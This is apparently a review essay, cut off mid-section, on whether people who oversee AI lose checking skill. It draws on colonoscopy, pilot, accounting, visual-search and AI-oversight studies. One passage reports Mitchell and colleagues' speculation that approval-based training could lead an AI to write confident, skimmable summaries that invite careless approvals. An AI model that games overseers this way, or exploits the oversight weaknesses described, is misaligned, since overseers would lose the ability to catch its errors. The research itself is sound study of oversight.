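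Lack of practice is unlikely to explain such a fast drop. The doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, not far short of the 795 before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which AI reduced people's eye movements during colonoscopy, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

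If the same thing happened in Poland, the doctors were searching less actively but still had the skill, and a clinic might be able to reverse the fall quickly.

### What else could have lowered detection

Other things changed at the clinics that winter. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program for the year, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

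The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 percent of younger ones, so if the share of older patients fell by ten percentage points, the detection rate would fall by about two points even if the doctors performed just as well. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, and their estimate hardly changed. They also point out that men tend to have more adenomas, so the larger share of men should have raised the rate.

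They had much less information about why patients came. The reason was unknown for more than a third of patients, and it can greatly affect how often doctors find polyps. In a Norwegian study, doctors found polyps in 56 percent of patients who had returned for surveillance, but in only 30 percent of those who came because of symptoms.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study includes no withdrawal times. During withdrawal, the doctor slowly pulls the camera out and inspects the colon wall, and a doctor who hurries will see less. Without these times, nobody can tell whether the doctors spent less time looking. Zhou also says it is unclear whether all the later patients in the comparison had been randomly assigned to colonoscopy without AI.

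The results from days with AI are puzzling too. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the Polish doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have risen to around 36 percent. It was 25.3 percent, lower than before the clinics had AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Something may have lowered detection on days both with and without AI, such as patients having fewer adenomas or doctors becoming less attentive in general.

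Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the randomized trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials also did worse than usual when the AI was off. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

Another criticism comes from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), which finds real skill loss hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant decline in adenomas per colonoscopy or in advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. The result for adenomas per colonoscopy is weak evidence against a loss. The figure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20 percent, and the decline only narrowly missed statistical significance. The detection rate fell by almost the same proportion.

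The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, because the doctors kept finding about 0.06 per colonoscopy. But they found so few that the true rate could have fallen by almost half without the study detecting it. They may also have kept finding the obvious growths while missing small ones.

Chance could account for part of the pattern among clinics. The two clinics with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest falls, and the highest rate fell from 39.7 percent to about 28 percent. A clinic that has just had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, whether or not it introduces AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

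Comparing these clinics with similar Polish clinics that had no AI that winter would have settled much of this. The suspension of screening would have affected both groups, so a fall only at the clinics with AI would have been far more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classifies evidence from a single before-and-after study like this one as a "signal", which can suggest a hypothesis but not establish it.

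Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Mori largely accept that. Replying to letters in the journal, they called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but object to treating it as simple damage. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the colon wall or judging which growths matter. That could well be a good trade when AI is available, though the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. It would be a worse trade for an overseer, who needs to spot problems unaided when the AI checker fails. Van de Sande and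 colleagues agree that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions don't preserve the skills people need without AI.

### Detection that held up in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in detection over three years at a single Japanese center. The center installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, and doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked detection with a running total of how far results were above or below the expected level.

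Doctors who found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before AI was introduced later got better at finding them in colonoscopies done without it. Other doctors showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this a reassuring signal, but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

The doctors could also have improved over the three years for other reasons. If ordinary experience raised their detection rate by four points and AI lowered it by two, the rate would still rise by two. To detect the loss, the study would have needed a comparison group of doctors who worked through the same three years without AI.

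Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the study found more large adenomas and more cancers in the group without AI. They found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of patients without AI and 0.7 percent with it. Henry and East suggest that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If they are right, AI harms detection while it is running, and the doctors' unaided skill could be intact.

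Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers in one group and 16 in the other. (In a group of 2,356 patients, 31 cancers would be 1.3 percent, so the figures in the reply don't quite agree.) The cancers averaged about two centimeters across, large enough that a doctor would hardly need AI to see one. Okumura's team therefore thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed.

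This is plausible, but it weakens the original study, because a hidden difference large enough to double the cancer rate might also have changed how many adenomas there were to find.

In a newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed the same 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of five millimeters or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma.

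Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found such polyps in 28.3 percent of patients before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. Three of the six had a higher rate at the end than at the start, and the other three had a lower one. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9 percent of patients before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after its removal. Some of these seven did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors, this group was about as likely to find a polyp at the end as at the start.

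The experienced doctors' detection rate could plausibly have fallen by about five percentage points, not much less than the fall in Poland. AI also made no clear difference to their detection rate while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing could explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any effect on the Norwegians may have worn off as they went back to working alone. On average, their colonoscopies in the last phase were about four months after those in the AI phase. The Norwegian study therefore doesn't show how well people work on the day a tool fails.

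| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Detection without AI | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before AI arrived, then on days between AI days | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Different patients in the second period |
| Okumura and colleagues | Throughout three years of AI use | Held steady or improved | Ordinary improvement could hide a loss |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Before AI, then after its removal | 28.3% before, 27.2% after | Doctors may have relied on AI very little, or had time to recover |

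All three results could be true. Doctors might search less actively while they are used to having AI, recover when it is gone, and keep improving over the years. But a random change in patients could have produced the Polish result by itself.

Doctors differ in how much they rely on AI, which is another reason to expect mixed results. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI for colonoscopy. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, while most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using the tool. Someone who ignores an aid keeps practicing without it, so a study of highly experienced people may find no loss of skill simply because they never handed over any work. The Polish doctors couldn't choose which days AI was on, but they could still have paid little attention to it.

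Learning with AI from the start doesn't seem to have left trainees worse off. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a Polish study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), three doctors who had trained with AI later found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients without it, compared with 30.3 percent for three doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI tool came from the same product line as the one in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. Because each group had only three doctors and they weren't randomly assigned, the difference may only mean that one group had more careful doctors. The AI-trained doctors spent almost a minute longer withdrawing the scope, and Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look thoroughly.

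### Pilots who turned everything off

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers can safely take it away in a simulator. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to find out how prolonged use of automation affects manual flying. The pilots had learned to fly by hand but had since spent most of their careers with the autopilot doing much of the flying.

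The researchers took the automation away in stages, according to Inside Science. They first turned off the autopilot, so pilots had to steer by the computer's instructions. They then turned off the flight director, which gives those instructions, so pilots had to work out their course from the instruments. Finally they turned everything off, and the crews had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that, for each task, the researchers recorded whether a pilot strayed significantly from the intended speed, altitude or course.

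The pilots' manual flying skills had declined less than their thinking skills. They were rusty at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft, but had largely kept both skills. They had more serious trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, remembering the next steps and making planned changes along the route. They also had difficulty recognizing and dealing with failed instruments.

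This fits the meta-analysis by Arthur and others, in which mental skills faded faster than physical ones. But Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots got used to automation, so some of the pilots may always have found it hard to navigate without a map. Sixteen pilots are also too few for a precise estimate of how much skill a typical pilot loses.

Recent practice seems to matter more than a long career. Gan and Gan describe a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach to a runway by hand. How much the pilots had flown recently predicted their performance better than their total flying experience or the time since flight school. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and others also linked manual flying performance to recent experience.

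Both studies were observational, and pilots who have flown a lot recently may differ in other ways, such as the routes and aircraft they fly. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a reviewer with twenty years of experience is still sharp. Regulators apparently share this concern, since US law requires airline pilots to have made a minimum number of recent takeoffs and landings.

The colonoscopy studies also give reason not to assume that more experienced doctors do better. In Poland, doctors who had been out of medical school longer were no better at finding adenomas. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in a larger share of patients in every phase of the study. These doctors may have inspected the colon more carefully, though Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may also have overestimated the size of some polyps.

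### Accountants who lost their software

The doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, but accountants studied by Rinta-Kahila and others had used a non-AI automated system continuously for more than ten years. Lenharo reports that when the system was gone, the accountants had forgotten how to do several of their routine tasks.

They could be expected to forget some things, since the software had been doing those tasks. Their situation is closer to that of the plant operators Bainbridge worried about than to that of a reviewer who reads AI-written code all day. But the case suggests that people can stay in a profession for a decade and still forget parts of it. An accountant might look at finished accounts every month without remembering how to calculate one of the entries.

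That would make work harder to check as well as to do. Suppose accounting software spreads the cost of a $12,000 machine equally over five years, and the company expects to sell the machine for $2,000 afterward. The machine loses $10,000 in value, so the yearly charge should be $2,000. If the software ignores the sale price and charges $2,400, the accounts will still look normal. An accountant who remembers the calculation can catch the error in seconds, but one who has forgotten it can only compare the figure with last year's, which will also be wrong if the software made the same mistake then.

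### Which parts of expert checking look fragile

Skills that people have practiced thousands of times seem to last. The pilots could still scan their instruments after years of automation, and the Japanese and Norwegian doctors could still find growths. An experienced code reviewer would probably keep reading code fluently for a long time and recognize a familiar bug if she looked straight at it.

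A code reviewer whose checker marks suspect lines is more likely to have trouble deciding where to look when the marks are missing. If the Polish doctors did search less actively, they picked up the habit within months, while still working without the aid on many days. The reviewer could easily pick up the same habit. Without the marks, she might give the riskiest ten lines of a change no more attention than the rest.

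The ability to keep an up-to-date picture of the system also looks fragile, since Casner's pilots struggled with this. A reviewer needs to know which other programs depend on the one she is checking and what her colleagues changed last week. If the checker tracks this for her, she may approve a change that looks harmless but breaks something elsewhere.

Over the years, professionals seem most likely to lose the ability to do calculations and procedures that a tool carries out from start to finish, as the accountants did. Those who still do them without the tool now and then should keep more of that ability, although none of these studies shows how often is enough.

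The pilots' difficulty with failed instruments is perhaps the most worrying result for people who check AI output. A pilot with a faulty altimeter has to notice that one reading doesn't fit the others and decide which to believe. A code reviewer faces a similar task when her automated checker approves a faulty change. She would need her own idea of what the code should do, and a reason to trust it over a tool that is nearly always right.

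## How reviewing AI output differs from the practice that was studied

Most of the evidence on assisted practice comes from people who worked on short problems, encountered errors often and soon learned the right answers. Overseers usually work under different conditions, some of which should protect their ability to check AI output. Other conditions suggest that overseers would do worse than the people in the experiments did.

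### Reviewers who already know the work

The experiments in which beginners learned less with AI probably overstate the danger to experienced reviewers, at least in familiar work, because these reviewers already have the skill. Their main risk is losing it. There is less evidence for that risk, and the evidence from colonoscopy is disputed.

This protection lasts only while the work stays the same. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced developer has an AI agent write code in a programming language that is new to her. The experiments on beginners then apply to her too.

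Knowing a field doesn't guarantee good checking either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that Biro and others had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. They missed omissions about as often as factual mistakes. This is a reason not to assume that experts start out good at checking. It doesn't show that AI had weakened the physicians' skills, since they may have been skimming or may always have been poor at this kind of review.

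### Mistakes that nobody reports back

Learners in most of the experiments found out whether they were right, but a code reviewer may not hear about a missed fault for months, if at all. But if she flags sound code, its author will probably object the same day. She therefore gets much more feedback about false alarms than about misses, which could teach her to flag less.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how 36 programmers oversaw an AI coding agent. In each of two rounds, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a fault that made an automatic check fail, and one with a "silent" fault that the check didn't catch. The programmers knew the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, test it, edit it or question the agent before handing it in.

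In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults, or 28 percent. In the second round, after seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35, or 51 percent. About 92 percent of attempts in both rounds included some check beyond the automatic one, but participants recognized the fault in 54 percent of attempts in the second round, up from 31 percent in the first.

This is encouraging, because it suggests that people can get better at overseeing AI within a single session if they see their results. But everyone saw their results, so practice alone could explain the improvement. Some people may also have just become more suspicious. One said that failing a task in the first round made them think there might be a trap. The researchers did not report how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so it is unclear whether participants got better at telling good code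 from bad.

Without feedback, the programmers were mostly unaware that they had missed anything. They failed to fix a silent fault in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came right after a program that had failed the automatic check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks. A real drop would matter a great deal for overseers, who may see dozens of correct outputs between failures.

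It is well established that people learn more when they find out the right answer. Review work lacks this feedback, so there is strong reason to expect reviewers to learn less from practice than the people in these experiments did. Nobody seems to have measured how much less they learn over months of ordinary reviewing.

### When errors are rare

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images for a target missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. Someone overseeing a mostly correct AI system is also looking for something rare, its errors.

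Researchers think that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they call something a target and give up searching sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was 1.80 standard deviations higher, a very large shift, but their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller.

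When faults are rare, people might raise their threshold for flagging changes to avoid false alarms. The reviewer from the earlier example caught 80 percent of faulty changes and wrongly flagged 20 percent of sound ones. If only 10 of the next 1,000 changes are faulty, she would catch 8 of them at the same threshold but raise 198 false alarms. If she raises her threshold so that she flags only 5 percent of sound changes, she will raise about 50 false alarms, and her colleagues will find her much easier to work with. However, she will catch only about 5 of the 10 faults, even though she can tell faulty changes from sound ones as well as before.

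The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and others tried seven changes to the task, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that helped people find more rare targets was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were frequent and people got feedback. This change also led to more false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

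Professionals show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which even novices did not miss more lesions of a rare type, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

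A particular kind of fault can be much rarer than faults overall. Mitroff and Biggs analyzed data from a game in which players screen airport luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see, but a reviewer who is good at catching common bugs could still be much worse at catching a kind she sees once a year.

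Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce the number of missed cases. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells on average. Taking the majority verdict of several students raised the miss rate.

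If each of three people catches a fault with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of them catch it is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers vote independently and each has an 80 percent chance of noticing a fault, the majority catches 90 percent of faults. If each has only a 30 percent chance, the majority catches 22 percent, because people who notice the fault are usually outvoted. A company with three reviewers per change should therefore investigate any change that even one of them objects to, although this will cause more false alarms.

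Review work lacks feedback, so reviewers may learn less, but they may also be less biased toward approving everything. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the threshold shifted more when people found out after every item whether they had been right. Someone told a hundred times that they were right to find nothing learns to expect nothing. In some experiments without feedback, people's threshold did not rise at all. Reviewers can still learn in other ways that faults are rare, however. The students who missed half the cancerous cells got no feedback during the main part of the experiment, but the researchers had told them how many cells were cancerous.

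Most of this evidence comes from visual searches, in which people may decide within seconds. Code review takes longer and depends more on reasoning. The closest parallel outside visual search may be checking email for attacks. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* concludes that attackers have the advantage when attacks are rare. It also describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 20, 5 or 1 percent of messages were malicious. The effect probably occurs in code review too, but its size there is uncertain.

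Rare errors mainly make people less ready to flag items, so the low-prevalence effect is not a form of deskilling. But a test in which half the items are faulty will probably overestimate the share of faults a reviewer catches at work. Rare errors also give reviewers less practice. A reviewer who checks 2,400 changes a year, of which 1 percent are faulty, will encounter 24 faults. If a tenth of those are of one kind, she will encounter that kind only two or three times a year, and may not notice it.

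### When help is present but wrong

An overseer usually still has her AI assistant when it makes a mistake, so her unaided skill matters only if she uses it, and people often don't. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people with an imperfect aid miss problems it fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts did this too, and training or instructions had not prevented it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, but even then they noticed fewer errors than people who did the task by hand.

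In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in the kind of work overseers do. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Some people worked alone, and others had one of two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. For each question, the researchers used the most common answer from three people.

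| Kind of help | Accuracy overall, without and with help | When the model was wrong, without and with help | Change when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suggested answers | 62.5% and 61.7% | 36.7% and 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Question divided into parts | 62.5% and 64.5% | 36.2% and 21.8% | +11.5 points |

People with Sonnet's suggestions were about as accurate overall as people without them, but they were much less likely to be right when Sonnet was wrong. Working alone, Sonnet answered about 653 of every 1,000 questions correctly. People without help got 498 of those right, along with 127 of the 347 that Sonnet got wrong. People with help got about 545 and 70 right. They gained about 47 correct answers on questions Sonnet got right, but lost about 57 on questions where they could have corrected it.

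This loss would be even harder to see with a better model. If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same but Sonnet were right 95 percent of the time, its suggestions would raise their overall accuracy from about 74 to 80 percent. They would still correct little more than half as many of its errors as they did alone. A company that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that its overseers had improved.

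Offering alternatives did not prevent the problem. Sometimes the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. When this happened on questions about deception, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer or its explanation may have been more convincing.

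The help also made people worse at recognizing unsafe plans. They correctly judged 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 84.9 percent with divided questions, and 81.2 percent with suggested answers. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help, so people may have become more inclined to call a plan safe.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected the groups' answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The participants were paid online workers rather than experts in the subjects they judged. The researchers also defined "wrong" by the answer the model gave when it worked alone, which was not always the advice people saw. On two sets of factual questions, the model could search the web when it worked alone but not when helping people.

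The study also measured how people performed while they had help. Nobody tested them afterward without it, so the drop from 36.7 to 20.6 percent is not evidence that they lost any skill. The drop fits the earlier research on automation, and together they give good reason to think that an overseer will catch fewer of an assistant's errors while it is running than her unaided ability suggests.

### When the work is beyond the reviewer

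People in this study who worked without help correctly answered only about 37 percent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Some questions are hard for both people and AI, so a person checking AI output alone may be least reliable where the AI is wrong.

In the programming study, self-rated beginners in the language fixed 17 percent of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that people need to know the work itself and not just the tool.

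In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this. A programmer could find the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. To think of that test, she would have to understand how refunds work and suspect that the code mishandles them.

Across all the silent faults, programmers tested something relevant to the task in only 40 of 71 attempts. In 35 of those, they produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, but in five of the 35 they didn't recognize the problem. One participant said they had understood the expected output but not all of the code, so they accepted the code and ran the tests.

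If a reviewer catches only 10 percent of some kind of fault before assisted practice, the practice can lower her catch rate by at most 10 percentage points. She would still miss 90 percent of those faults if she kept all of her ability, so deskilling is a small part of the problem. She may never have learned to find them, or the work may be too long and complicated for anyone to check alone in the time available.

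However, people can sometimes check work they couldn't have produced. A programmer who could not write a fast sorting program can easily see whether its output is in order. Shi and colleagues suggest that AI could help by providing evidence, tests or smaller questions that people are able to judge. An overseer would then need to judge well whether those tests are enough, a skill that few experiments in this literature have measured.

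### Whether overseeing AI wears away the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is more general and that "oversight degrades the overseer." They extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps and ask a person to approve some of them. To approve a step properly, the person has to understand the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee what could go wrong. But agents produce plans, messages and results faster than a person can read them, and after many requests the person may start approving without paying much attention.

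As she delegates more, she also has fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and work things out herself. Mitchell and colleagues think that this weakens her skill and her understanding of the situation, so she becomes even less able to question the agent. She may also rely on shortcuts. They cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

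Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, a tired person's careless approval counts as much as a careful one. The AI could then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would encourage more careless approvals. This could happen without anyone intending it, but they present it as a possibility and don't show that it has occurred.

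Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that these effects are modest and that people will adapt as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, and cite users who report losing focus and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model.

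The reply explains why agents are hard to supervise, but its evidence for lasting harm is weak. Brain activity while someone writes with AI doesn't show how well they will find errors without it a month later. People who report losing focus may be right, but their focus could recover after a break.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and records of what an agent did would help, but say that people rarely study explanations closely and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The results with Sonnet's suggestions are consistent with this, since each suggestion came with a reason and people still corrected fewer errors.

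A more ambitious objection is that AI will align so well with what people want that it no longer needs close oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that safety rules currently rely on human oversight. They add that people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers, so training AI on their preferences could reward qualities that make people less critical.

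Gan and Gan's argument combines three problems that they treat separately: deferring to a tool, losing track of the current situation and losing skill. There is good evidence that people defer to AI, and some that they lose track of automated work. Evidence that overseeing AI causes people to lose skill is much weaker. Gan and Gan conclude that existing studies have not isolated the effect of a change in practice on how well people later detect errors on their own.

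Some findings also go against Mitchell and colleagues' claim that oversight in general degrades the overseer. The programmers fixed more silent faults after seeing their results, and the medical students who read scans with AI did better immediately afterward when working without it. Both groups made their own judgments and had some way to learn from them. The claim is more plausible for someone who spends all day approving an agent's steps, seldom learns which approvals were mistakes, and no longer does any of the work herself.

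## How checking ability can be kept up and tested

An organization that depends on its reviewers to check AI output unaided needs to know how skilled they are likely to be when the checker fails, how to maintain that skill, and how to measure it.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan model checking ability as a stock that shrinks unless people top it up:

ability next period = surviving share × ability now + what new practice and training add

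If 85 percent survives each period, a team with 2 units keeps 1.7, so it has to add 0.3 to stay level.

Gan and Gan measure ability in units of d′ squared because independent sources of evidence add up on that scale. The team's total is the small amount that untrained staff could detect (0.25), plus the team's trained skill and the checker's contribution. They simulated three organizations that differed only in how good their checkers were. Each chose the amount of practice and training that minimized its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. The table shows the results at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

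| Checker | Checker's contribution | Skill kept | Errors caught with checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strong checker lets its skill decline because skill makes little difference while the checker works. If it kept 5.12 units of skill instead of 0.48, it would catch 99.9 percent of errors instead of 99.3 percent. With the weak checker, the same extra skill raises detection from 53 percent to 87 percent.

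These figures come from a simulation, and Gan and Gan chose its inputs for illustration, including the rate at which skill fades. They also assumed that skill fades without practice, so the simulation is not evidence that reviewers lose skill, and the colonoscopy studies leave that assumption in doubt. The pattern may not hold for every tool, since some tools may be more useful to an expert than to a novice.

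Over a long run that includes checker failures, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weak checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. Someone who needs protection when the checker fails will care more about the second comparison, and an organization that minimizes average cost may not provide that protection. In the simulation, requiring the strong-checker organization to always be able to catch half of all errors on its own would add about 15 percent to its costs.

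### How much skill to hold in reserve

A company might plan to retrain its reviewers once the checker fails, but that can't help with the work they have to review in the meantime. Suppose the team needs 1 unit of ability, loses 10 percent each period, and would wait four periods for new training to take effect. It has to cover the period when the checker fails and the three after it. If it starts with exactly 1 unit, it will have 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73. To have 1 unit left after three losses, it must start with R units, where:

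R × 0.9³ = 1, so R = 1/0.729 = 1.37

The team therefore needs 37 percent more ability than the job requires. If it lost 20 percent of its ability per period, it would need 1/0.8³, or 1.95 units, almost twice what the job requires.

A company would need a smaller reserve if some training were already under way, or if checking by hand during the failure restored people's skill. It may need hardly any if it can delay releases until the checker is back. The calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of the loss rate, which nobody has measured for AI-assisted code review.

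### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The easiest proposal is to have reviewers record their own verdict before seeing the tool's. Radiologists already work this way with many approved AI products. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes this "second-reader" approach, in which they read the images alone and then look again with the AI's analysis.

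There is good evidence that thinking before seeing an AI's answer makes people less likely to accept wrong answers while they have the tool. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, in which they decided before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

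| Help | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI's answer at once | 8% | 56% |
| A design that made people think | 27% | 57% |

The thinking designs more than tripled the share of meals people got right when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The three designs did not differ significantly, so judging first had no clear advantage over a half-minute wait.

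Overall accuracy hardly changed either. Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the table implies that on those meals people using the thinking designs were correct about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the answer at once. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that such designs make people follow correct advice less often. A company might accept this drawback if the errors its checker misses are the dangerous ones. It shouldn't choose a design by asking reviewers which they prefer, because people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong.

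The benefit may not extend to harder judgments. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three designs of this kind did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

The little evidence available gives no sign that judging a claim before seeing the AI's answer preserves skill. The health-claims study that Trattner reports randomly assigned 552 American adults to practice in different ways. One group saw the AI's answer first, while another saw evidence and had to judge the claim before the answer appeared. About eight days later, 474 people returned to judge 16 new claims without AI. The judging-first group's odds of being right were 0.79 times those of the answer-first group. If the answer-first group had been right 70 percent of the time, the judging-first group would have been right about 65 percent of the time, with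 a plausible range from 59 to 70. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the groups also differed in the feedback they got and their chances to revise.

Judging first also leaves a record of what each reviewer thought before she saw the tool's verdict, which the company can compare with faults found later. The record may understate her ability, since she might be less careful when she knows the tool will check the same code next.

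### Telling people how they use the AI

Another approach is to leave the tool unchanged and give people information about their own habits. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 people practicing fractions. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request. Between problems, some people saw a message about how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their learning, which also prompted them to consider whether they understood the method. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

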